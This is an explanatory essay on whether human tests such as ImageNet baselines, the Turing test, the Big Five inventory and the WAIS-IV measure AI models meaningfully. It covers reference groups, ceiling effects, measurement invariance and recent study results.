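# Measuring artificial intelligence and exceptional people with tests made for ordinary humans

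## What a score on a human test means, and what the claim says

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are based on human tests or human performance. Sometimes researchers give a machine a questionnaire or an exam written for people. Other times they write new questions but use a human result as the score to beat, or rate a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. Psychologists have refined human tests for more than a century, and they know fairly well what a given result implies about an ordinary adult. Researchers disagree about whether the same result implies anything similar about a machine. Some hold that human tests cannot measure AI systems, because people built the tests around limits of perception and memory that machines do not share. A related complaint, which predates AI, is that these tests also fail for a few exceptional people.

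ImageNet shows how much such a comparison can depend on the human score. It is a large collection of photographs that computer-vision researchers use to compare image classifiers. In its standard task, a program must say which of 1,000 categories a photograph shows. The usual score in the early years was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the program's five guesses matches the label on file. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a paper by four Microsoft researchers, reported an error of 4.94% and compared it with a "human-level" figure of 5.1%. In their subtitle, the researchers claimed to have surpassed human-level performance.

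The 5.1% error rate came from one person. He and colleagues describe how the organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition measured it. The labeller first trained on images from the set to learn which categories existed, then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images, with 13 example pictures beside each category name. A second labeller, who had practised less, got about 12% wrong on 258 images. A human baseline is a result like this, which researchers compare with an AI system's result on the same task.

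Sampling alone gives an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way, and the machine's lead was only 0.16 points, or about two images in 1,500. The choice of person matters much more. Machines had already beaten the second labeller in 2014, when three of the competition's entries had error rates between 6.7% and 8.1%. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a year-long experiment with five trained labellers, in which only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. So machines overtook people at ImageNet in 2014, 2015 or 2020, depending on which people they are compared with (and, for the last date, on a fairer answer key as well).

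A second problem with the comparison is that the two error rates, though nearly equal, come from different kinds of mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledged that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Most of people's errors on ImageNet came from confusing closely related kinds, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or from not realising that a category was on the list. Overlooking one of 1,000 category names has to do with memory, not eyesight, and a classifier cannot do it because it scores every category. The classifier instead failed on pictures of spotlights and restaurants, where a person uses an understanding of the scene.

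### How a test gets its meaning

A psychological test starts from a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or reasoning ability. The test's makers write questions that people with more of this quality should answer differently from people with less, and try them out on a sample. They then keep the questions that separate stronger from weaker candidates and discard the rest, as the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle described in Communications of the ACM. They most often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together.

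Test makers drop questions that nearly everyone gets right, because those questions don't distinguish between candidates. Law exams, for example, don't check whether a candidate knows that a dropped glass falls. Their makers can assume that anyone who takes the exam has this kind of common knowledge, but they can't assume that a machine does.

The makers then give the finished test to a norming sample, a group of people who represent the intended population, and that group's results define what a given score means. A raw score of 31 out of 40 is informative only when we know how other people scored, for example that 84 in 100 people of the same age scored lower. An IQ also describes a person's position relative to the norming sample, so an IQ of 100 means only that the person scored at the sample's average.

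*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the two usual criteria for judging a test. Reliability is consistency, for example between two versions of the same test. Validity is whether the test measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable but not valid. When a quality can't be measured directly, psychologists call it a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects it. A mathematics test in difficult English has poor construct validity for recent immigrants because it partly measures their English.

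*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) described a simple algorithm that used a search engine to count how often two words appeared near each other on web pages. On 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign applicants to universities, the program got 74% right. Applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%, reportedly enough for admission to many universities. Peter Turney, an AI researcher, presented the result as a recommendation for his program. Applicants who do well on synonym questions also tend to be able to follow a lecture, but the program had no means of following even a paragraph. The questions and marking were sound, but the inference from a synonym score to wider ability, which holds for applicants, has no reason to hold for a program that counts words.

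A test also loses information about subjects who score at the top or bottom of its range. The loss at the top is called a ceiling effect. For example, a good speller and a national champion would both get ten on a spelling test of ten easy words. The loss at the bottom is called a floor effect, as when a calculus exam gives zero both to a pupil who has mastered fractions and to one who cannot count.

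ImageNet scores have a ceiling because people wrote the answer key and made mistakes, so a classifier can lose points for a correct answer. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had more than one correct label. On a cleaner subset, where the best models exceed 97%, *When does dough become a bagel?* found that nearly half of the answers still marked wrong for those models were correct.

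The tail of a distribution is its rare extreme end, such as adults over two metres tall. An outlier is a case in the tail, such as a professional basketball player in a survey of office workers. Test makers know least about the tails because hardly anyone in a norming sample comes from them. A sample of 2,000 people will include, on average, only two with a one-in-a-thousand ability, which is too few to calibrate a scale.

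### The claim, taken apart

The objection to human tests for AI usually arrives as one complaint. It contains three, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

(a) The test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

(b) The range of the test may end below the subject.

(c) The verdict may depend on which people set the reference.

The most fundamental doubt is whether a test measures the same thing in subjects it wasn't made for. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it an "ontological error" to treat an AI system's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait, because test makers fit and validate their items, scoring and interpretation on a defined human population, and validity can fail outside it. To measure the same thing in different groups, a test needs measurement invariance,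 which means that subjects with the same level of a construct have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

Intelligence tests for people often reward quick answers, on the grounds that quickness and ability tend to go together. This link does not hold among language models. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) points out that smaller models typically run faster but are not more intelligent.

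Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had raised a more general worry in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), that a computer with separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. This is seldom a worry with people, because someone who does well on shape puzzles has rarely practised only shape puzzles. François Chollet made the same point about test design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that test makers rely on unspoken assumptions about the test taker, which are hard to enforce on a machine.

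One reply is that large language models may have acquired something like human traits because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, full of human values, beliefs and personalities. Researchers who give these models personality questionnaires commonly assume this. It could be true of some traits and false of others, and the only way to find out is to check each test. That requires agreement on the construct the test is meant to measure, which is often missing. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), researchers walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or on whether it exists as a core property of such systems.

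The worries about range and reference groups also apply to people. A school test that ends at the school's curriculum gives a mathematically gifted child the same full marks as a diligent one. The same chess play by a nine-year-old prodigy is extraordinary compared with that of other nine-year-olds and unremarkable compared with that of grandmasters. If human tests measure AI systems badly for these two reasons, they should measure exceptional people badly too, and psychologists have had a long time to notice and look for remedies. Exceptional people are therefore a useful comparison, because a fault that also appears with them comes from the scale or the reference group and is not specific to machines.

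### French and the seagulls

The psychologist Robert French made a classic version of the argument long before there were language models to test. He criticized the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In this test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) agrees with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that the test demands much more than intelligence.

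French told a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there, unable to define flight, track a real seagull on one radar screen and a candidate machine on another. They certify that the machine flies if they can never tell the two apart. This test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds, which do fly. It tests only for the flight of Nordic seagulls, and French thought the Turing test likewise tests only for human intelligence.

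The story is only an analogy. The paper's main argument relies on what French called subcognitive questions, which reveal the mostly unconscious associations between concepts that people build up over a lifetime. For instance, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after they have seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test, then give both candidates the same task and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the group's average.

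A critic may find reaction times unfair, so French moved to questions that look like ordinary conversation. The interrogator asks how plausible "Flugblogs" is, from 0 to 10, as the name of a breakfast cereal, how good "Flugly" is as a name for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, and how dry leaves rate as hiding places or pens as weapons. As before, the interrogator polls people beforehand on fifty to a hundred such items and compares the answers. No dictionary contains "Flugly", yet people who share a culture largely agree that it suits the bear and not the star, because it sounds like "cuddly" and "snugly" and recalls the Ugly Duckling. The comparison would therefore expose a machine that had not lived as people live.

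French thought that banning these questions would not repair the test, because any question that probes analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations. He asked the reader to imagine a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers would mean something different to it, and a patient interrogator would detect the difference, though nobody believes that the position of the eyes affects intelligence. He also objected that the test is all or nothing, while intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders to dogs to adults. Test makers would call this a very high floor.

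French made two separable claims. He predicted that no machine could pass the test without having experienced the world as people do, and he held that failing it is no evidence against intelligence in general. Turney accepted that the test is too narrowly human but disputed the prediction. He argued that the associations French had in mind leave traces in text, so a program with enough text can recover them without a body. He put three of French's questions about "Flugly" to the search engine, fixing the method in advance and allowing himself one try for each. On a scale from 1 to 10, "Flugly" scored 1 as a name for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for a teddy bear.

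The order matches French's intuition, but the evidence is thin. The actress's score rests on a single web page and the accountant's on four. French also thought the name was a good one for the accountant, and an interrogator who compares each rating with a human average would notice a 2. Turney showed that text contains some of this information, but not that a machine could answer a hundred such questions without being detected.

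Language models have since provided much stronger evidence against the prediction. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of cases when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. French had stressed that the interrogator and both candidates share a culture, so tests in smaller language communities are also relevant. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a Finnish setting would make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3, a result consistent with guessing.

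Five minutes of conversation is a milder test than a battery of rating questions checked against a poll, so French's strictest version of the test may remain unpassed. But Turing's own forecast was about five minutes, and a model that has never had a childhood, ridden a bicycle or smelled anything has met it. The result largely supports French's point about meaning. GPT-4.5's rate of 73% means that it matched the participants' idea of a person better than actual people did, not that it is more human than people are. French's confidence that whatever passed would have human intelligence depended on there being only one way to pass, by living a human life. There is now another way, which again raises the construct validity question of whether the same answers indicate the same ability.

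### Why people keep comparing

The obvious defence of using humans as a reference is that people ask questions about AI that involve comparisons with humans. An employer wants to know whether a system can do a paralegal's work. A government wants to know whether a chatbot can give a beginner the skills of a trained virologist. Answering these questions requires finding out what paralegals and virologists can do. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski went further, holding that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established and validated tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss this definition in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*.

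That definition is open to the worry about machines built for the test. The modest version is much easier to defend. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. An employer who compares a system with paralegals on the actual work is asking about performance, and need not settle whether the machine "reasons". For this purpose the doubt about constructs matters much less, at least while the test tasks resemble the job, but the doubt about the reference group matters as much as before. A system may draft contracts better than a first-year paralegal and worse than one with ten years' experience, and "better than humans" does not describe either finding accurately.

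In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models, with a checklist of recommendations drawn from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation. They found that researchers' methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. They recommend choosing carefully which people to recruit, giving people and machines the same items and comparable instructions, estimating uncertainty, and publishing the details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the review for a typical fault, in which a developer reports that a model scored "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

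STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, includes part of this advice. Under the standard, a developer should report who the people were and how the developer recruited them, what their results were and how the researchers elicited them, and how the human test differed from the machine's. For ImageNet's 5.1%, those details are one trained labeller, 1,500 images, and example pictures on the screen. Kaiming He and colleagues gave them all in their text, but the phrase "human-level performance" leaves them out. STREAM does not require a human baseline in every case, but a developer who omits one should explain why it would be inappropriate or unfeasible and offer another comparison.

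## The Big Five personality inventory given to language models

Answering a personality questionnaire is not a useful skill in itself, so the score matters only as a sign of a trait. If something other than personality produces a language model's answers, the questionnaire does not measure the model's personality, even with a full description of the human comparison group like the one recommended in STREAM.

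The best-known questionnaires of this kind measure five broad traits known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to new ideas and experiences. One of them, the Big Five Inventory-2 or BFI-2, has 60 statements, twelve for each trait. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half of the statements are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. For example, "Tends to be quiet" is a reverse-keyed statement for extraversion. Before averaging, the scorer subtracts each answer to these statements from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1.

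Reverse-keyed items stop people who agree with everything from getting high scores on every trait. They get middling scores instead, as this example with four extraversion items shows:

| Statement | Person's answer | Rescored | Model's answer | Rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Is talkative | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Is sometimes shy (reversed) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
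| Average | | 3.0 | | 3.0 |

The person likes company and isn't shy, but doesn't say much. The model answered 4 to every item, so its answers describe it as both talkative and quiet. The person and the model both score 3.0. On the full BFI-2, giving the same answer to every item produces exactly 3.0 on all five traits. Average trait scores in one reference sample of people ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a profile of all 3.0s looks unremarkable for a person.

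In the revised version of their position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use this weakness to criticise a common type of study. Researchers give a model the inventory, find that its averages are close to human ones, and conclude that it has a humanlike personality. This conclusion was never at much risk, because if the averages had differed, the researchers could have said that the model had a different personality.

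### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who specialise in measurement write the link between a trait and an answer as an equation. In its simplest form, for item number i, it is:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢ·ξ + eᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer. ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe and which is set to zero for the average person. The intercept aᵢ is the answer we expect from the average person. The loading lᵢ is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The residual eᵢ is the effect of everything else on the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

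Suppose the item "is talkative" has an intercept of 3.2 and a loading of 0.8. Someone one unit above average in extraversion should answer about 4. A scorer infers ξ from the answers, which works only because someone has estimated the intercepts and loadings on a sample of people.

Those estimates are valid for another group only if the test has measurement invariance. William Meredith defined it in 1993 by the condition

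F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every possible answer, every trait level y and every group g. F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a given answer or a lower one, and the vertical bar means "given that". So at any given trait level, the group makes no difference to the answers.

A test can be invariant even if groups differ in the trait itself. For example, people in Boston could be less extraverted on average than people in San Francisco. The test would not be invariant if equally extraverted people in the two cities tended to answer differently, perhaps because "outgoing" means something slightly different in each city.

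Because nobody can observe ξ, researchers check invariance indirectly, usually with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items depend on which trait and set all the other loadings to zero. Software then finds the remaining values that best reproduce the correlations in the data, and fit indices measure how close the match is. One such index is the comparative fit index (CFI), for which researchers usually want a value of at least 0.95.

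If the factor model fits each group separately, researchers fit both groups again with the loadings forced to be equal and check whether the fit gets clearly worse. If it doesn't, they also force the intercepts to be equal, and then the residual variances. Equal loadings mean the items reflect the trait equally strongly in both groups. To compare average scores, researchers need equal intercepts as well, since otherwise one group could score higher just because its members agree more readily with the items.

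### Tests on three models

Researchers soon noticed that models answer questionnaires inconsistently. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a test is reliable only if a model's answers don't depend on the order of the answer options. Six months later, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 using the checks that psychologists apply when they give a test to a new group of people.

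Their first experiment used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had completed online. For each respondent they calculated an "agree bias", the average rescored answer on ordinary items minus the average on reverse-keyed items. People average close to zero, while the model in the table above has an agree bias of 2. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 1.5, a level that fewer than one person in 200 reaches. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, larger than that of 89% of people. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback may cause the bias, because people rate the model's responses during this stage of training and may prefer a model that agrees with them.

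The second experiment used the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2). Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, but the GPT models gave nearly identical answers each time, even at settings that make their output more random. Sühr and colleagues therefore gave each model 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing, to simulate 100 respondents. In human data, the items form five clean blocks, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the three models produced these blocks, and only GPT-4 even partly separated ordinary items from reversed ones.

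The fit indices are more mixed. When all twelve items of a trait depended on that trait alone, GPT-4's average comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.78 and the human figure was 0.79, both of which are poor. When the researchers divided each trait into the BFI-2's three narrower facets (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy level), the human CFI rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55. When the inventory's developers added a factor for the general tendency to agree, the fit for people was acceptable or close to it, but for the language models the software could not find a solution.

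The researchers did not formally compare loadings between people and language models, because that comparison makes sense only if the factor model first fits each group, and no version fitted the language models' answers. This lack of fit is enough to rule out invariance in the form they tested.

A researcher who checked only reliability would have missed this. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently a scale's items are answered, was 0.94 for Llama 2, and 0.7 is normally acceptable. The CFI for the same answers was 0.49. Alpha is high whenever answers to the items rise and fall together, whatever the reason, so a model that gives flattering answers in some personas and unflattering ones in others could have a high alpha without having five distinct traits.

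### One item in people and in GPT-4

The BFI-2's openness scale includes an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In the 2026 position paper's comparison, the item's loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. In the GPT-4 runs, its loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, so openness accounted for 36% of the variation among people and about 6% among the runs.

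The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence. The runs had no personas, so they differed only through randomness in the model's output, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. If one person filled in the BFI-2 a hundred times in a row, most of the variation would also be noise, and nobody would expect to find five traits in it. The version of GPT-4 also dates from June 2023, so we can learn little about current models from its loadings.

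This weakness stems from the question of whether a language model is one individual or a whole population, which the position paper leaves open. The Big Five describe differences between people, so anyone recalibrating the inventory for models must first decide what counts as one respondent.

If researchers treat each model as an individual, they need a representative sample of models, and it isn't clear what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) treated models as individuals and gave a Big Five inventory to 244 of them from 49 families. Researchers who instead treat a single model as a population must create its members, usually with personas, and their results may depend on which personas they write.

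### What a failed test rules out

The position paper gives two reasons why a human score may not transfer to a model. The first is the familiar problem of population mismatch, since test makers calibrated the inventory on English-speaking adults. The second is construct mismatch. The Big Five summarise how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ in what they think, feel and do. Models may differ from one another in other ways, and a human trait such as anxiety may mean nothing for them. The paper compares this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean that the arm was dead.

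With more data, researchers could settle whether the inventory's factor loadings are the same for language models as for humans. Even if they are, the inventory might not measure personality traits in models. A model that had learned from human writing which self-descriptions go together could reproduce the human pattern on a questionnaire without behaving consistently with its answers elsewhere.

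When invariance fails, we can't say that a model is "more agreeable than 70% of people", because the same score no longer stands for the same level of the same trait in models and people. But the failure doesn't prove that models lack stable dispositions. Sühr and colleagues accepted in 2023 that a model might have some trait of its own that deserves the name "personality". The models' agree bias may even be a disposition. The researchers could measure it by comparing a model's answers to opposite statements, without assuming anything about extraversion.

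### The evidence for measurable personality

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, a 44-item one and eleven questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. They created 1,250 simulated respondents from each model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each model saw one item at a time, without its earlier answers, so those answers could not influence later ones.

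They then tested whether a trait's score on the long inventory correlated with its score on the short one. The average correlation was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model trained to follow instructions. It was close to zero for base models, which have learned only to continue text. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation was 0.00 in the base model and about 0.8 after training for chat.

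A good test should also distinguish between traits. The researchers required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The average difference was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The larger instruction-trained models' scores on the other questionnaires also mostly followed human patterns. For example, simulated respondents with high agreeableness scored low on aggression.

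A model's scores on different questionnaires might agree only because it answers questionnaires in a consistent style, so the team also compared the scores with other writing. They had four models write social media posts as simulated people, each described with adjectives that set a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Software that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Inventory scores and text ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

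The same description, for instance that the character is extremely talkative and energetic, preceded both the questionnaire and the posts, so the correlation shows that a capable model follows an instruction consistently in two tasks. The nine levels also spread the simulated people evenly from one extreme to the other, while most real people are near the middle, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. For both reasons, the result does not show that the inventory works better for models than for people. It also does not show how the model behaves when nobody has assigned it a character.

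### Why the two sides disagree

Sühr and colleagues suggested two explanations for the difference. The 300-item inventory may suit models better than the BFI-2, partly because longer tests tend to be more reliable, or Google's PaLM models may be better at simulating a range of human personalities. Both are plausible, but the choice of statistics probably matters at least as much. Serapio-García and colleagues based their verdict mainly on correlations between total scores, while Sühr and colleagues tested whether the individual items had the structure that justifies adding them up.

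The Google and Cambridge team examined item structure in an appendix, using an exploratory analysis that did not fix the loadings in advance. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, a little over 72% of items loaded on the expected trait, which the researchers called imperfect but relatively strong. In Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did. Yet Mixtral had excellent reliability, a correlation of 0.80 between the two inventories, and a gap of 0.40 between same-trait and different-trait correlations. A researcher could report from these results that personality measurement works in Mixtral or that it doesn't, depending on which checks they give weight to.

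Where the two teams tested the same models, their results also agree more closely than their conclusions do. Both found that GPT-3.5 had acceptable reliability but that its scores did not separate the traits well. Its gap in the Google and Cambridge study was 0.28, below the required 0.40.

The two claims are also about different things, so both can be right. Serapio-García and colleagues describe "synthetic" personality in a model's output, and the peer-reviewed version of their work, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the finding to some models under specific prompting configurations. Sühr and colleagues deny that a human inventory measures human personality in a model. A developer may be able to use the inventory to check whether a chatbot stays in an assigned cheerful character, but a journalist can't use it to find out whether the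 chatbot is more neurotic than the average reader.

### Scores and behaviour

Most people who give a model such a test want to predict what it will do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* examined whether test scores predict models' behavior, using standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality instead of the Big Five. Jana Jung and her colleagues treated each of 17 models as one individual, without assigning personas. They did no factor analysis because, they argued, nobody knows what a proper sample of models would be.

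The models' answers stayed fairly consistent when the researchers reworded the items, and most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the answers much more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale. With the options in their original order, the models' scores on different tests were related roughly as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, but with only 17 models, the margin of error extends to about zero.

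To measure behaviour, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and advise on moral dilemmas. They measured sexism, for example, by how much the letters differed in stereotyped words. If the questionnaires worked, the models with the highest scores should also have shown the most bias in these tasks. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, and weak or negative for morality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", wording of a kind that studies of hiring associate with a disadvantage for women.

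Each questionnaire had only one matching task, and a count of stereotyped words is a rough measure of sexism. Still, the gap between questionnaire scores and behavior damages the practical use of such tests more than a poor fit index does, because a developer could release a biased model because it had a low sexism score. One likely cause is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's training against offensive opinions, whereas a request for a reference letter does not. Rewriting the items for machines may not close the gap, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) found the same gap across 25 models with a scale derived from what language models do.

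## The Wechsler intelligence scale given to AI models

An intelligence test has right answers, so a language model cannot do well on one just by describing itself favourably, as it can on a personality questionnaire. Clinical psychologists use the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale more than any other intelligence test. In 2024 researchers, mostly at Google, gave ten AI models a large part of the scale's fourth edition, the WAIS-IV.

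A psychologist gives the WAIS-IV to one person at a time, in short subtests whose questions get harder as they go on. The subtests belong to four indexes:

- Verbal comprehension: saying how two words are alike, defining words, answering general-knowledge questions.
- Perceptual reasoning: completing visual patterns, fitting pieces into a shape, rebuilding a design with coloured cubes.
- Working memory: repeating and reordering series of digits, doing arithmetic without paper.
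- Processing speed: copying symbols or spotting them in a row, against the clock.

Each index has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The full-scale IQ combines the four indexes and uses the same scale. Each subtest is scored from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

### How 2,200 people produce a score of 160

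The publisher normed the WAIS-IV on about 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90. If scores follow a bell curve, we can work out how many people in a sample of that size should reach a given score:

| Score | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it | Expected number in 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 |
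| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |

There is a 93% chance that such a sample contains nobody at 160, yet the test's tables go that high.

Publishers rank the raw scores of people of similar age and give each rank the score it would have on a bell curve, so a raw score better than 84% of the age group becomes a 13 on the subtest. They smooth out irregularities and extend the conversion to the highest possible raw score. They then add up the subtest scores and convert the totals into indexes in much the same way. The age groups are small. The group aged 25 to 29 had about 200 people, and a group that size should include, on average, only 0.3 people who score a 19. Percentiles this high therefore come from a fitted curve based on very few people's scores at that level.

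The publisher has also issued extended norms for its children's scale, which go up to an IQ of 210. On a bell curve, about one person in 9 trillion would score that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The extra points may still help rank gifted children, but they can't show how rare a score is in the population, as an IQ normally does.

### Top marks for words, bottom marks for pictures

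In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) turned the test's instructions and questions into prompts, and two clinical psychologists marked the answers by the manual's rules. Some models took the original wording literally. When told to listen, one replied that it was a text-based assistant and couldn't hear.

Most models did extremely well with words and numbers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 in verbal comprehension. Four models scored 150 in working memory, the highest score that index allows. Only six of the ten could process images. Five of them scored between 50 and 58 in perceptual reasoning, below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, at the 10th percentile. All six got the lowest possible mark on Picture Completion, in which people say what is missing from a picture.

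The researchers could not calculate a full-scale IQ because they had left out the processing-speed subtests. A single score would have been misleading anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning. The average is 112, the score of a moderately bright person, but none of the three scores is close to it.

The results also depend heavily on the examiner's choices. The researchers left out a timed copying task because they saw no faithful way to give it to a model, which might get the top mark if it could answer in text and the bottom mark if it had to hold a pencil. They also replaced the cube subtest with Figure Weights, a puzzle about balancing scales that the manual allows as a substitute. Because a model has no age, they had to choose an age group to compare it with, and they chose 25 to 29. On tasks that get harder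 with age, the same answers would have scored higher against the norms for 80-year-olds.

Gemini Nano, a small Google model, is the clearest case of a subtest giving a misleading result. It scored 19 out of 19 for general knowledge, but 4 for defining words and 1 for saying how two words are alike. In people, general knowledge is a fair sign of wider verbal ability, but Nano had the knowledge without the wider ability. Turney's program was similarly limited to synonyms, but Nano's limits show up in its scores on other parts of the same test.

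### The AIQ benchmark

Researchers can learn only from a score of 150 or 50 that a model is somewhere beyond the end of the scale, so they can't use such scores to follow progress. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a replacement, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) benchmark. It has 428 multiple-choice questions in nine subtests, most of them modelled on the WAIS-IV. The AIQ's digit series range from 2 to 1,600 digits, while those on the WAIS-IV stop at nine. The researchers compared models with one another, not with people, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference.

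These are the results for three of the six Gemini models they tested:

| Subtest | Questions | Score by guessing | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 20% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 20% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Finding the copy of a series | 18 | 25% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding its reverse | 18 | 25% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
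| Sorting digits | 18 | 25% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 25% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Completing patterns | 45 | 20% | 36% | 62% | 80% |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 20% | 28% | 69% | 97% |
| Missing parts of pictures | 49 | 25% | 55% | 63% | 80% |

OpenAI's models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, showed a similar uneven development in visual reasoning.

The algebra questions come in two versions based on the same equations, one describing balanced scales in words and the other showing them in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better on the version in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 right on both, so the weakness with pictures seen in 2024 has almost disappeared. Pattern completion also improved, from 36% to 80%. Identifying missing parts of pictures improved more slowly, from 27 to 39 correct answers out of 49.

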